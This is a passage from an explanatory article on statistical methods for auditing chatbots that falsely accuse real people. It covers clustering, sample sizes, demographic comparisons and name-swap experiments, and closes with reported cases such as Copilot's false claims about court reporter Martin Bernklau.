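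An auditor can estimate the per-answer rate from just one answer about each of many randomly chosen people, but can't then tell whether accusations are frequent for a few people or occasional for many.

### Why 20,000 answers can be worth 4,000

The invented audit that gave three different rates also shows how much repeated answers are worth. Of its 20,000 answers, ten about each of 2,000 people, 60 contained false accusations, all against the same 12 people. Suppose that each of the 12 had exactly five accusing answers. If all 20,000 answers were independent, the approximate 95 percent interval for the per-answer rate would be:

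0.3% ± 1.96 × √(0.003 × 0.997 / 20,000) = 0.22% to 0.38%

But the answers are not independent. Once the auditor knows that one answer about a person contains an accusation, the next is far more likely to contain one too. Statisticians call this clustering, and measure it with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is the share of all the variation in the answers that comes from differences between people:

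- Variation between people: 0.006 × 0.5² − 0.003² ≈ 0.0015
- Total variation: 0.003 × 0.997 ≈ 0.0030
- ρ ≈ 0.0015 / 0.0030 ≈ 0.5

The design effect shows how many times larger clustering makes the variance (the square of the standard error). With m answers per person:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5

The 20,000 answers are therefore worth about 20,000 / 5.5, or 3,600, independent ones, and the interval widens to 0.12 to 0.48 percent.

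This calculation slightly overstates the clustering because it treats five accusations in ten answers as each person's exact rate, although chance also affects that count. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) use an estimator that accounts for chance in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. For this audit, it gives a ρ of 0.44 and a design effect of 5.0, so the audit gives about as much information as 4,000 independent answers, and the interval is 0.13 to 0.47 percent.

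These intervals are symmetric, which makes them a poor approximation for rare events. The Wilson interval avoids this problem and runs from about 0.17 to 0.52 percent for 4,000 independent answers. The per-person rate counts each person once, so it needs no correction for clustering. Twelve people out of 2,000 is 0.6 percent, with an interval of about 0.3 to 1.05 percent.

An auditor can also avoid the formulas by resampling. A program draws 2,000 people at random from the 2,000 in the audit, allowing repeats, and keeps all ten answers for each person it draws. It calculates the rate from those answers, then repeats the draw and the calculation several thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the rates. Drawing single answers instead of people would repeat the original mistake.

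Clustering is just as strong in other tests of language models. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found correlations between 0.59 and 0.95. On average, a model's five runs either all succeeded or all failed on about 80 percent of the problems. Miller analysed a reading test with many questions about each passage and found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. No published audit appears to have estimated the correlation for accusations.

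The correction is not always necessary. As *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) explains, it assumes that the people in the sample represent others outside it. If the 2,000 people were all the candidates in an election, and the auditor wanted to describe only them, chance would affect the answers but not which people were included. The interval would then be about 0.24 to 0.36 percent.

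### More people or more repeats

For a sample that stands for a longer list, the variance of the per-answer rate has two parts:

variance = (B + W/m) / N

Here N is the number of people, B is the variation between people and W is the variation among answers about the same person. More repeats reduce only W/m, while more people reduce the whole expression. In the invented audit, B is about 0.0013 and W about 0.0017, after the correction for luck. The table shows several ways to divide 20,000 answers between people and repeats if the accusations follow the same pattern.

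| People | Answers about each | Approximate 95% interval | Chance of catching a claim that appears in 5% of answers about someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 0.22–0.38% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.21–0.39% | 10% |
| 4,000 | 5 | 0.17–0.43% | 23% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.13–0.47% | 40% |
| 400 | 50 | 0–0.66% | 92% |

Suppose the auditor starts with 2,000 people and one answer about each. Asking ten times instead of once narrows the interval by 29 percent but takes 18,000 more answers. Adding 2,000 people narrows it by the same amount with only 2,000 more answers. With the same 2,000 people, no amount of repetition would narrow it by more than about a third. In Zhou and colleagues' programming test, that limit was 14 percent for a typical model.

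People cost more than answers, however. Cen and colleagues made about 2.5 million requests to OpenAI's models for $17,222, including free credits, which is less than a cent per answer. Each new person in an audit needs a profile and a search for namesakes. With the same symbols, Zhou and colleagues' formula for the most efficient number of repeats is:

m = √(W/B × cost of a person / cost of an answer)

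If preparing each person costs $4 and collecting and judging each answer costs five cents, about ten repeats are right for the invented audit. If preparing each person costs only 20 cents, two are enough. Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating B and W from a pilot with two or three repeats. But for accusations this rare, a pilot with 200 people would probably find only one or two who were affected, too few for a useful estimate.

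An auditor who wants a rate for a whole profession should therefore include as many people as the budget allows, and ask about each one at least two or three times to see whether accusations recur. More repeats make sense for finding affected individuals, or for comparing two settings, such as search on and off, for the same person.

An auditor can also combine many names with many repetitions by working in stages. The auditor asks about everyone three times, then asks many more times about the people the chatbot accused and a random sample of the others. The main rate must exclude the extra answers, since the auditor chose some of those people because the chatbot had already accused them.

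Repeats can also use different wordings of the same kind of question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) describes how to divide a budget for MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. The choice of test questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance. Using the budget first for more questions, then for more wordings, roughly halved the error.

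### When an audit finds no accusations

An audit that finds no accusations can still set an upper limit on the rate. If the true per-person rate is p, the chance that a random sample of n people contains nobody the chatbot accuses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the rule of three, the same rule that limits how many accusations a judge model could have missed:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

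An audit that finds no accusations among 300 people is still compatible with a rate as high as 1 percent, which would be 1,000 people on a register of 100,000 doctors. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent requires finding no accusations among 3,000 people.

The n in this rule is the number of people. Answers about the same person are not independent, so asking about each of the 300 people ten times does not lower the limit from 1 percent to 0.1 percent (three divided by 3,000 answers). The repeats do make the finding stronger, because the 1 percent limit then applies to people whom the chatbot accuses at least once in ten answers, rather than in a single answer.

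For a single person, repeats are the only evidence available. Someone who asks a chatbot about themselves ten times and gets ten harmless answers can only conclude that the rate of harmful answers is probably below 26 percent. (The rule of three gives 30 percent, because it is less accurate for small numbers of answers.) After 50 harmless answers, the limit is about 6 percent.

### Reporting accusations that concern a few people

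The number of people behind the 60 accusing answers changes the margin of error as well as the per-person rate.

| How the 60 accusing answers are spread | Per-person rate | Design effect | Approximate interval for the per-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people, one answer each | 3% | 1 | 0.23–0.37% |
| 12 people, five answers each | 0.6% | 5 | 0.13–0.47% |
| 6 people, all ten answers each | 0.3% | 10 | 0.06–0.54% |

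The simplest way to report this is to publish how many people had each number of accusing answers, from zero to ten. Readers can then calculate the per-person rate, the correlation and the interval. For the invented audit, the list would show 1,988 people with none and 12 with five.

Reporting the rate without the person who had the most accusing answers also helps. Here it would fall only from 0.30 to 0.28 percent. If it fell by half, the original rate would reflect that person more than the profession.

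When several answers accuse the same person, the auditor should note whether the accusation is always the same. A recurring accusation may come from a web page, a namesake or something the model learned in training. If the story changes each time, as Bing Chat's invented election scandals did, the model is more likely to be making it up. The accused people may also have something in common. If five of the 12 were dentists at a practice with a real fraud case, the audit would have found fewer than 12 separate problems.

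### Why a repeated answer need not be true

A model can repeat a mistake as consistently as a fact, as the models that kept calling people ambidextrous did, so seeing the same accusation in nine answers out of ten does not confirm it. Agreement between different companies' models is not proof either. Programmers install ready-made pieces of code, called packages, by name, and models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) checked the package names in almost 200,000 answers from five models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek against the official registries. All five models had invented the same 104 names. The models may have learned similar patterns from similar training text, and the same could happen with a person whose name often appears near reports of a crime.

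Asking a judge model to check an accusation several times has the same weakness, and ten such checks are weaker evidence than checking a court record once. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, across 21 combinations of model and prompt, ten judgments of the same item were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. More repetitions would barely help, because the effective number of judgments cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between repeated judgments of the same item.

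### What it means to reproduce an audit

A second auditor should be able to reproduce the rate, within its margin of error, on a fresh sample from the same list. The two audits will rarely collect the same sentences from the chatbot, and they do not need to. Dalla Pria and colleagues instead use "reproducibility" to mean that answers stay similar when the question is reworded, so an auditor should state which meaning applies.

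Suppose a second audit tests 2,000 new people and finds that the chatbot accuses 20 of them, compared with 12 in the first audit. The two results are consistent, because even if nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. If the gap is too large to attribute to chance, the possible explanations depend on how the second audit was designed.

| What the second auditor does | What could change the rate, besides chance |
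|---|---|
| Labels the stored answers again | Different judgments by the labellers |
| Asks about the same people in the same week | Very little, unless an update falls in that week |
| Asks about new people from the same list in the same week | Very little, if both samples are random |
| Asks about the same people months later | Updates to the product, new web pages or new events in people's lives |

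Relabelling stored answers takes little work and can correct mistakes long after the product has changed. Churilov originally reported 127 package names that all five models had invented. In November 2026, Churilov checked the names in the stored answers from April against the live registries and found that 26 of the 127 came from correct code, in which a real package's module had a different name from the package. After all the corrections, which nobody could have made without the stored answers, 104 names remained.

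The archive should contain the following:

- **Product and version.** The auditor records the product name, whether the answers came from the website or the API, and the exact version identifier if the company supplies one. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may change a model behind an unchanged name, and that OpenAI offers a "system_fingerprint" field to help users track such changes.
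- **Date and time of every answer.** A start and end date for the whole audit is not enough to locate an update that happened halfway through.
- **Settings.** These include the temperature, reasoning level, system prompt, language, location, memory and web search. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), an audit of 17 chatbots, gives a useful example. It states that the researchers used no system prompt, a temperature of 1.0 and a limit of 5,000 tokens per reply, and it follows a published reporting guideline for chatbot studies.
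- **Prompts and full answers.** The auditor keeps the exact text of both, in the order of collection, with abstentions, error messages and any search queries the product displayed.
- **Sources.** Links are not enough, because pages change. The auditor saves a copy of each page the chatbot cited and each page the labellers used, with the date. The researchers behind *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) state that they checked facts on 1 August 2026 against the web as it existed that day.
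- **Code, labels and plan.** The archive holds the program that sent the prompts, every labeller's original decisions and the program that calculated the rates. It also needs the plan the auditor wrote beforehand and a dated list of departures from it. Churilov's list has 20 entries, and notes which of them came before the first live check of the registries.

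## Comparing demographic groups

An audit can measure whether a chatbot falsely accuses real people in one demographic group more often than those in another. It can also test whether a name alone changes what the model writes. These comparisons need different experiments, and their results may not agree.

| | Real people | Paired invented names |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor compares | Rates of false accusation among, say, male and female doctors on a register | Answers to the same question about an invented doctor, with only the name changed |
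| What can cause a difference | Names, press coverage, namesakes, occupation, country and anything else that differs between the groups | Only the name |
| What the result can't show | Which of these causes is responsible | How often the chatbot accuses real people |

A model that treats male and female names identically may still falsely accuse real men more often than real women if more men share a name with someone who has a conviction. A test with invented names would not detect this difference. A model might also treat two invented names differently but make no such distinction between real doctors, because a web search finds a page about each of them. Latanya Sweeney's study of arrest advertisements used real people's names, so it could not fully separate the effect of a name from the effect of its owner's prominence.

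### Labelling real people

People are usually the best source for their own gender or ethnicity. Volunteers can state both, and North Carolina's voter file records the race that voters report. For well-known people, auditors can use records such as Wikidata, although many entries are incomplete. When neither source is available, researchers often infer a person's group from their name.

*Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) measures how much guessing people's race distorts a comparison between groups. The researchers had several programs label the race of 19,998 North Carolina voters, then calculated the difference between the shares of Black and White voters registered as Democrats. Based on the race voters reported themselves, 73.3 percent of Black voters and 20.4 percent of White voters were registered as Democrats.

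| Source of the race labels | Estimated gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Voters' own answers | 52.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.8 |
| pyethnicity, a program trained on voter files | 27.2 |
| A program that uses only surnames | 19.5 |
| BIRDiE, a statistical method that uses probabilities instead of labels | 54.1 |

Every program that gave each voter a single label understated the gap by 36 to 65 percent. The surname program labelled 82 percent of Black voters as White, so its "White" group contained many Black Democrats. *ℓBISG* (2026), which proposes another way to infer race, shows that under certain assumptions single labels always shrink the measured gap, in proportion to the share of people they misclassify.

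The same would happen to accusations. Suppose a chatbot falsely accuses 1.2 percent of one group and 0.6 percent of another of the same size, and a program puts 30 percent of each group in the other one. The measured rates would be 1.02 percent (0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) and 0.78 percent, so the measured gap would be 0.24 percentage points instead of the true 0.6.

Missing labels can distort a comparison in either direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only about half of the voters, and was right about 89.3 percent of those it labelled. The Black voters it marked "Unknown" were older than Black voters in general. White voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but Haiku's labels gave a difference of 10.3 years. An auditor should therefore publish how many people in the sample have no label, and check whether they differ in prominence from the rest.

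BIRDiE came closest to the true gap. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) introduced this method, which estimates race and the outcome together. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place. That is plausible for party registration but doubtful for accusations, because the chatbot responds to the name itself. For example, it could accuse someone because they share a surname with a notorious fraudster, regardless of their race.

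Labels from language models pose another problem. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly labelled the race of 90.4 percent of 1,000 US local officials from their names and cities. The model may have recalled some officials from its training text instead of inferring their race. If so, its labels will be more accurate for prominent people, and an auditor could mistake a difference in labelling accuracy for a difference in risk. Checking a sample of labels by hand at each level of prominence would show whether accuracy varies with prominence.

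Gender is often, but not always, easier to infer. Among political scientists whose work appears in academic citations, every program Pipal and colleagues tested was right about at least 97 percent of the people it labelled. They also tested 10,000 Chinese given names written in Latin letters, deliberately including many that both men and women use. Even a program that always chose the more common gender for each name would have been right about only 79.7 percent of the people with those names.

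### Matching people on prominence, occupation and country

Two groups of real people rarely have the same amount of press coverage, so an auditor can match people with similar coverage before comparing them. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, which tested whether models credit authors for their quotations. They took race and gender from Wikidata where they could. For everyone else, they asked two language models and kept only the people on whom the models agreed. When they manually checked 200 authors, they found errors for 1 percent.

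The researchers then matched Black and White men and women by the number of Google results for their names, which gave 742 authors in each of the four groups. When asked who had written a quotation, GPT-5.1 was right 26.7 percent of the time. Its accuracy for White men was about ten percentage points higher than for any other group. When asked only for the context of a quotation, it named no author for 47.1 percent of White men's quotations and 63.9 percent of Black women's.

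A model may have learned more about one author than another even when both have equally many search results, because websites may repeat one author's quotations far more often. When Berman and colleagues put the correct author's name in the prompt, GPT-5.1 failed to give it for 3.6 percent of White men's quotations and 3.9 percent of Black women's. Much of that model's gap therefore probably came from differences in what it had learned about the authors. A gap remained in some other models, such as GPT-OSS-120B, which omitted or misstated the author for 15.3 percent of White men's quotations and 26.4 percent of Black women's.

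The direction of these gaps doesn't predict who is more likely to be falsely accused. If a model mentions Black women less often, it gives them less credit, but it also has fewer opportunities to accuse them.

To compare the accusations a model makes against women and men, an auditor could match each woman on a medical register with a man who has the same specialty, works in the same country and appears in a similar number of news articles. Country matters because it affects the language of the coverage and how much of it is online, and the risk of being accused may also differ between jobs. Some women will have no close match. Leaving them out changes whom the result describes, so the auditor should report how many women were excluded.

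### When adjustment removes part of the disparity

Comparing matched people tests a narrower question than comparing everyone on the register. In this invented example, the two comparisons give opposite results.

| Press coverage | Share of women | Share of men | Women falsely accused | Men falsely accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 90% | 60% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Some | 10% | 40% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
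| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 0.70% | 1.04% |

Among people on the register, the chatbot generates accusations more often against men than against women because more of the men have some coverage, which raises the risk for both sexes. Among people with similar amounts of coverage, it generates accusations more often against women. Both results are correct because the first comparison includes the effect of men's greater coverage and the second removes it.

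*Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (2022) describes a way to report both results, by splitting a gap into the part that would disappear if some intermediate factor were equal and the part that would remain. If women had the same coverage as men, 1.30 percent of them would face a false accusation (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2.5). The gap between women and men then splits as follows:

0.70 − 1.04 = (0.70 − 1.30) + (1.30 − 1.04) = −0.60 + 0.26

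The difference in coverage lowers women's rate by 0.60 points relative to men's, and the remaining difference raises it by 0.26. This interpretation assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both coverage and accusations. A famous namesake, for instance, could both inflate the count of news articles and attract accusations.

Whether to adjust for news coverage depends on why it differs between groups. If newspapers write less about women because of their sex, coverage is one way sex affects the risk, and adjusting for it removes part of the disparity the auditor set out to measure. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) warn in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* that leaving out a relevant factor or adjusting for an irrelevant one can distort a test for discrimination. They propose adjusting only for an estimate of how useful each decision would be, and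 they applied this method to 2.2 million police stops in New York.

False accusations serve no legitimate purpose, so differences in jobs or press coverage can't justify a higher rate for one group. The unadjusted gap is therefore the fairest measure of who bears the harm. Gaps adjusted for those differences are useful for finding the cause.

Adjustment can also create a gap. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) explains that this can happen when adjusting for a collider, a variable that two other variables both affect. Having a Wikipedia article may be a collider. If women need greater achievements than men to get an article, then in an audit limited to people with articles, the women will be more accomplished on average than the men, even if the sexes are equally accomplished in general.

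### A 2024 study of notable people

An early study of real people shows how much the choice of list matters. Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now obsolete, on three lists: company founders from a Forbes list, Nobel Prize winners, and Oscar winners for best actor and actress. They described an achievement and asked for the person's name, for example by asking who won the Nobel Prize in a given subject and year. They sent each prompt five times at each of three temperatures.

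The table shows the miss rate at temperature zero, which is the share of answers that gave a wrong name or none.

| List | Model | Women missed | Men missed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | GPT-3.5 | 94.0% | 95.0% | 0.58 |
| Founders | GPT-4 | 60.9% | 65.8% | 0.022 |
| Oscar winners | GPT-3.5 | 37.5% | 29.2% | 0.007 |
| Oscar winners | GPT-4 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 0.42 |
| Nobel winners | GPT-3.5 | 24.1% | 35.2% | below 0.001 |
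| Nobel winners | GPT-4 | 2.0% | 4.3% | 0.019 |

GPT-3.5 missed actresses more often than actors, but it missed male Nobel winners more often than female ones. Prominence may explain the reversal, since female Nobel winners had 260 percent more Google results than male winners on average, while female Oscar winners had 17 percent fewer than male ones. Rhue and colleagues did not match people on prominence, so they could not say how much of either gap it explained.

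The gender comparison for founders depends on whether declining to answer counts as an error. GPT-4 failed to name female founders less often than male founders, but it was more likely to give a wrong name for a woman and more likely to decline to answer for a man. The researchers inferred gender from first names, so some labels may be wrong. The test also provides little evidence about accusations, because a wrong answer credited the wrong person with an achievement and did not accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

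### Experiments that change only the name

In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment that many audits of language models now follow. They sent fictitious résumés to employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago, and randomly assigned each résumé a name common among White or Black Americans, such as Emily or Lakisha. Because the assignment was random, a systematic difference in callbacks had to come from the names. Résumés with White-associated names received about 50 percent more callbacks.

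An auditor can do the same with a question such as "Has this dentist in Leeds been involved in any controversies?", inserting a different invented name each time. Pairs in which the chatbot accuses both people or neither show no difference, so the result depends on the pairs in which it accuses only one. If b pairs go against the first group and c against the second, McNemar's test compares them:

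χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If names made no difference, b and c would be about equal, and the result would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used this test on 14 models. They created 24,024 pairs of job applications that were identical except for the name, which was Black-associated in one and White-associated in the other, and asked each model whether to invite the applicant to a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo invited only the applicant with the White-associated name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black-associated name in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12 percent of all pairs, and χ² is about 186.

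| Model | Race gap, in percentage points | Favoured names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 | White-associated |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.01 | Black-associated |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.60 | Black-associated |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1.04 | Black-associated |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.70 | Black-associated |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | Black-associated |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.14 | No significant difference |

No model released since 2024 significantly favoured White-associated names. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how companies refine their models after pretraining. That is plausible, but the only evidence for the earlier direction is GPT-3.5 Turbo, the one model from 2023 in the panel.

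OpenAI researchers used a similar subtraction to test whether ChatGPT treats users differently based on their names. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) changed the user's stored name, compared pairs of answers, and subtracted the share of pairs that reversed a harmful stereotype from the share that fit it. Suppose a chatbot suggests teaching projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the user's name. A quarter of random pairs will give the woman teaching and the man engineering, and another quarter will do the reverse. The difference is zero, which is correct because the names had no effect.

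### Audits that found no difference

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no clear effect of names in a preregistered study, meaning that they chose the main test before collecting data. They sent 40,726 requests to five models about job applications, loans and emergency patients. Each application or patient file appeared with names that suggested different races and genders. The models had to rate people one at a time, make a yes-or-no decision, or rank four people. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

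An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them individually but penalised some of them when ranking them together. A later study, designed to check this result, found no such reversal. In its hiring task, ratings for Black-associated names were 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, about half the advantage in the earlier study.

A finding of no difference is only useful if the test could have detected one. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the rankings of emergency patients. When they added a gap of 0.50 positions, they measured 0.48. When they added a gap of 0.10, they measured 0.08, with a margin of error that included zero. In hiring, further data ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the earlier study's, but the data did not rule one out in lending or emergency care.

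The researchers' study design also affected the results. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions, about as much as the largest demographic effect in the rankings. In a check on the wording, Black-associated names at first appeared to lose 0.32 points, but the two groups of names had been attached to different applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference was 0.01. Someone auditing the accusations that models make could make the same mistake by asking leading questions more often about one group.

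The models also identified obvious tests. When four applications differed only in the applicants' names, the models ranked them all equal. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. That fell to 2 percent when the researchers also varied the applicants' qualifications. Asking about each invented dentist in a separate conversation would avoid putting the names side by side.

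*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports two studies in which the patient's race and sex appeared either as explicit labels or only through a name. The larger study covered 17 models in 24 configurations and made 1,386 comparisons, none of which remained significant after correction. Differences in pain ratings were smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. The findings on opioid decisions were less certain, and the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

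These results conflict less than they seem to. Vohra and Ravikiran found an average difference of 0.2 points across five models in the share of applicants shortlisted for jobs, with a margin of error from 0.5 points in one direction to 0.2 in the other. Qwen3.5-397B was in both studies, and the 1.04-point gap that Gao and colleagues found for it could disappear in such an average. The studies also used different applications, names and instructions. Young and Matthews report that *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) used 14.8 million prompts to show that different signals of the same group can lead to different conclusions about bias.

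In these audits, models rated, ranked or made decisions about people whose details were in the prompt. None of the audits measured false accusations, so they don't show whether a model that treats two résumés equally would invent a conviction more often for one name than the other when a user asks who the person is.

### Names differ in more than the group they suggest

A name can also be common or rare, old-fashioned or recent, and associated with wealth or poverty. If an auditor compares Emily with a much rarer name, the model's response may depend on how often each name appeared in its training data. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) tested small models by having them choose which of two first names fitted a sentence. The models tended to choose more popular names, although the order of the options had a larger effect than any characteristic of the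 names.

Models also split names into tokens unevenly. A tokenizer, the program that splits the text, might treat "Emily" as a single token and "Emilee" as two, "Emi" and "lee". *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) examined 12 tokenizers. Among 7,469 relatively common first names, 47.2 percent of those associated with White Americans were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6 percent of those associated with Black Americans. The figures were 49.8 percent for male names and 25.7 percent for female names. Differences in the names' frequency and length did not fully explain these gaps.

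Nayeem and Rafiei then compared single-token names with split names from the same demographic group, matched on frequency and length. The two kinds of name led to different internal probabilities for words such as "excellent" in a fellowship application. This doesn't prove that splitting was the cause, since nobody outside the companies can see how often each name occurred in training. Bhetwal and colleagues found no visible effect of token count on their models' choices, but they drew the names from lists of the 500 most popular, which may have left little variation to detect.

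Even when swapping a name clearly changes a model's output, the change may have nothing to do with identity. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, swapped names in professional profiles and measured how a search model's score changed. Using another name changed the score by 11.4 percent on average, while using an invented string changed it by 13.7 percent. Each figure comes from only five pairs of substitutions, so it is hard to tell whether the two effects differ in size.

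An audit of accusations can reduce these problems by using many names per group, matching them on frequency and number of tokens, and comparing names within the same group. If the results for Emily and Anne differ as much as those for Emily and Lakisha, the auditor has no evidence of a racial effect. When web search is on, the auditor also has to check whether any of the invented names belong to real people.

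### How a surname can lead to a confident false claim

A model can learn that a surname usually goes with some attribute and then apply that pattern to a person it knows nothing about. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested this with 20,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city. They linked surnames to specific values of these attributes and varied the strength of the link, ρ. With ρ at 0.9, the surname determined the attribute 90 percent of the time, and otherwise it was random. They trained small models on descriptions of half the people, then asked the models about others they had not seen.

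When ρ is zero, the surname gives no clue about where a stranger was born. The model spreads its probability over many cities, so its uncertainty helps reveal that it is guessing. When ρ is high, the model puts most of the probability on the city that usually accompanies the surname. It gives that city confidently and repeats it when asked again, although it has no information about this person. Methods that detect invented answers by looking for uncertainty therefore performed much worse as ρ rose.

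Wang and colleagues also trained the models to answer "I don't know" about unknown people. The training worked less well when surnames were strongly linked to attributes. Larger models, with up to a billion parameters, did no better. In GPT-5 and three other existing models, they found that wrong answers were more confident and consistent when the things in the question and answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles.

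The attributes in the experiment were harmless. If a model's training text often mentioned a surname in reports of organised crime, the same process could in principle lead the model to say that an unrelated person with that surname had committed a crime. No published study appears to have tested this. An auditor could do so by asking the model about many real people who share a surname and checking whether it makes similar accusations against them.

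Learned associations don't always produce a large imbalance between groups. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) examined the names that models invented when asked who wrote academic papers. The ethnic mix of the invented names was close to that of the real authors, with a Cramér's V of 0.031 to 0.035 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. The same kind of comparison would suit questions like Eugene Volokh's, where the model supplies the names.

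### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose a chatbot falsely accuses 0.6 percent of people in one group and 1.2 percent in another. An auditor wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference (the power of the test) and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if the groups are really equal. The number of people needed in each group is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

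= 7.85 × (0.00596 + 0.01186) / 0.006² ≈ 3,900

p₁ and p₂ are the two per-person rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk, and 0.84 to the 80 percent power. The auditor would expect about 23 accused people in one group and 47 in the other.

| True rates in the two groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.6% and 0.9% | 13,000 |
| 0.6% and 1.2% | 3,900 |
| 0.6% and 1.8% | 1,300 |
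| 6% and 12% | 350 |

Testing 7,800 people ten times each would cost about $35,000 at the prices assumed earlier ($4 per person and five cents per answer). Collecting more answers about fewer people is not a substitute, because answers about the same person are clustered. The same applies to invented names, so testing 40 names 1,000 times each still gives a sample of only 40 names.

Mislabelling greatly increases the number of people needed. In the earlier example, a program that assigned 30 percent of each group to the other brought the measured rates closer together, to 1.02 and 0.78 percent. Detecting that smaller gap would take about 24,000 people per group.

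Intersecting groups, such as Black women or Asian men, need large samples of their own. Four racial categories and two genders make eight groups, which would require about 31,000 people at 3,900 per group. Showing that race and gender combine to create an extra risk takes even larger samples. Suppose the rate is 1.2 percent for Black women and 0.6 percent for Black men, White women and White men. The auditor would need about 6,500 people in each of these four groups to detect that the gap between women and men is larger among Black people than among White people.

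Some groups may not be that large. If 2 percent of a register of 100,000 doctors belong to one ethnic group, the auditor can test at most 2,000 doctors from that group. Even comparing all 2,000 with the other 98,000 doctors on the register would give only about a 70 percent chance of detecting the difference between 1.2 and 0.6 percent.

Eight groups also allow 28 pairwise comparisons. If the groups were all equal and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 76 percent (1 − 0.95²⁸). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. Each group would then need about 7,800 people to keep 80 percent power. Vohra and Ravikiran used a less strict method, Benjamini–Hochberg, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences.

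An auditor with a smaller budget can choose one comparison before collecting any answers and formally test only that one. For the other groups, it is better to publish the number of people tested, the number accused and the margin of error, without declaring a difference. Later audits that use the same questions and definitions can add their own counts to these, provided they allow for changes in the product.

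## Testing whether occupation changes the risk

Some people's names appear in text about crimes because of their work. A court reporter signs hundreds of articles about trials, and a defence lawyer's name often shares a sentence with the client's. If language models confuse the people who report, judge or expose crimes with those who commit them, we would expect chatbots to falsely accuse these people more often than equally prominent people in other jobs. Two well-documented cases suggest that such mix-ups happen, but they don't show how often.

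### Martin Bernklau

Martin Bernklau covered trials in Tübingen, Germany, for decades and writes a culture blog. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Microsoft's Copilot to see how it presented his articles. According to heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, the answer was that a 54-year-old man called Martin Bernklau had faced charges of abusing children and had confessed in court. Other answers described him as an escaped psychiatric patient and as a man who cheated widows. In a television report transcribed by the video platform alugha, he reads out an answer describing him as a 37-year-old drug addict and hostage-taker.

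When he asked whether he really was a convicted father, Copilot said he was a father and called it unfortunate that someone with such a criminal past had a family. It also gave his address, phone number and directions to his home. According to heise, all of these offenders were defendants in trials he had covered. The two different ages fit that account, since they suggest Copilot attached several defendants' details to his name.

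Prosecutors declined to bring charges because no real person had written the statements, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*. A data protection office then contacted Microsoft, and the accusations disappeared but returned after three days.

### Brian Hood

In the early 2000s, Brian Hood worked for Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank. According to iTnews' *Reserve Bank whistleblower alleges ChatGPT defamation*, he told the authorities that officers of his company and another subsidiary, Securency, were paying bribes to win banknote-printing contracts. The Supreme Court of Victoria later commended his courage (Wilding, 2024).

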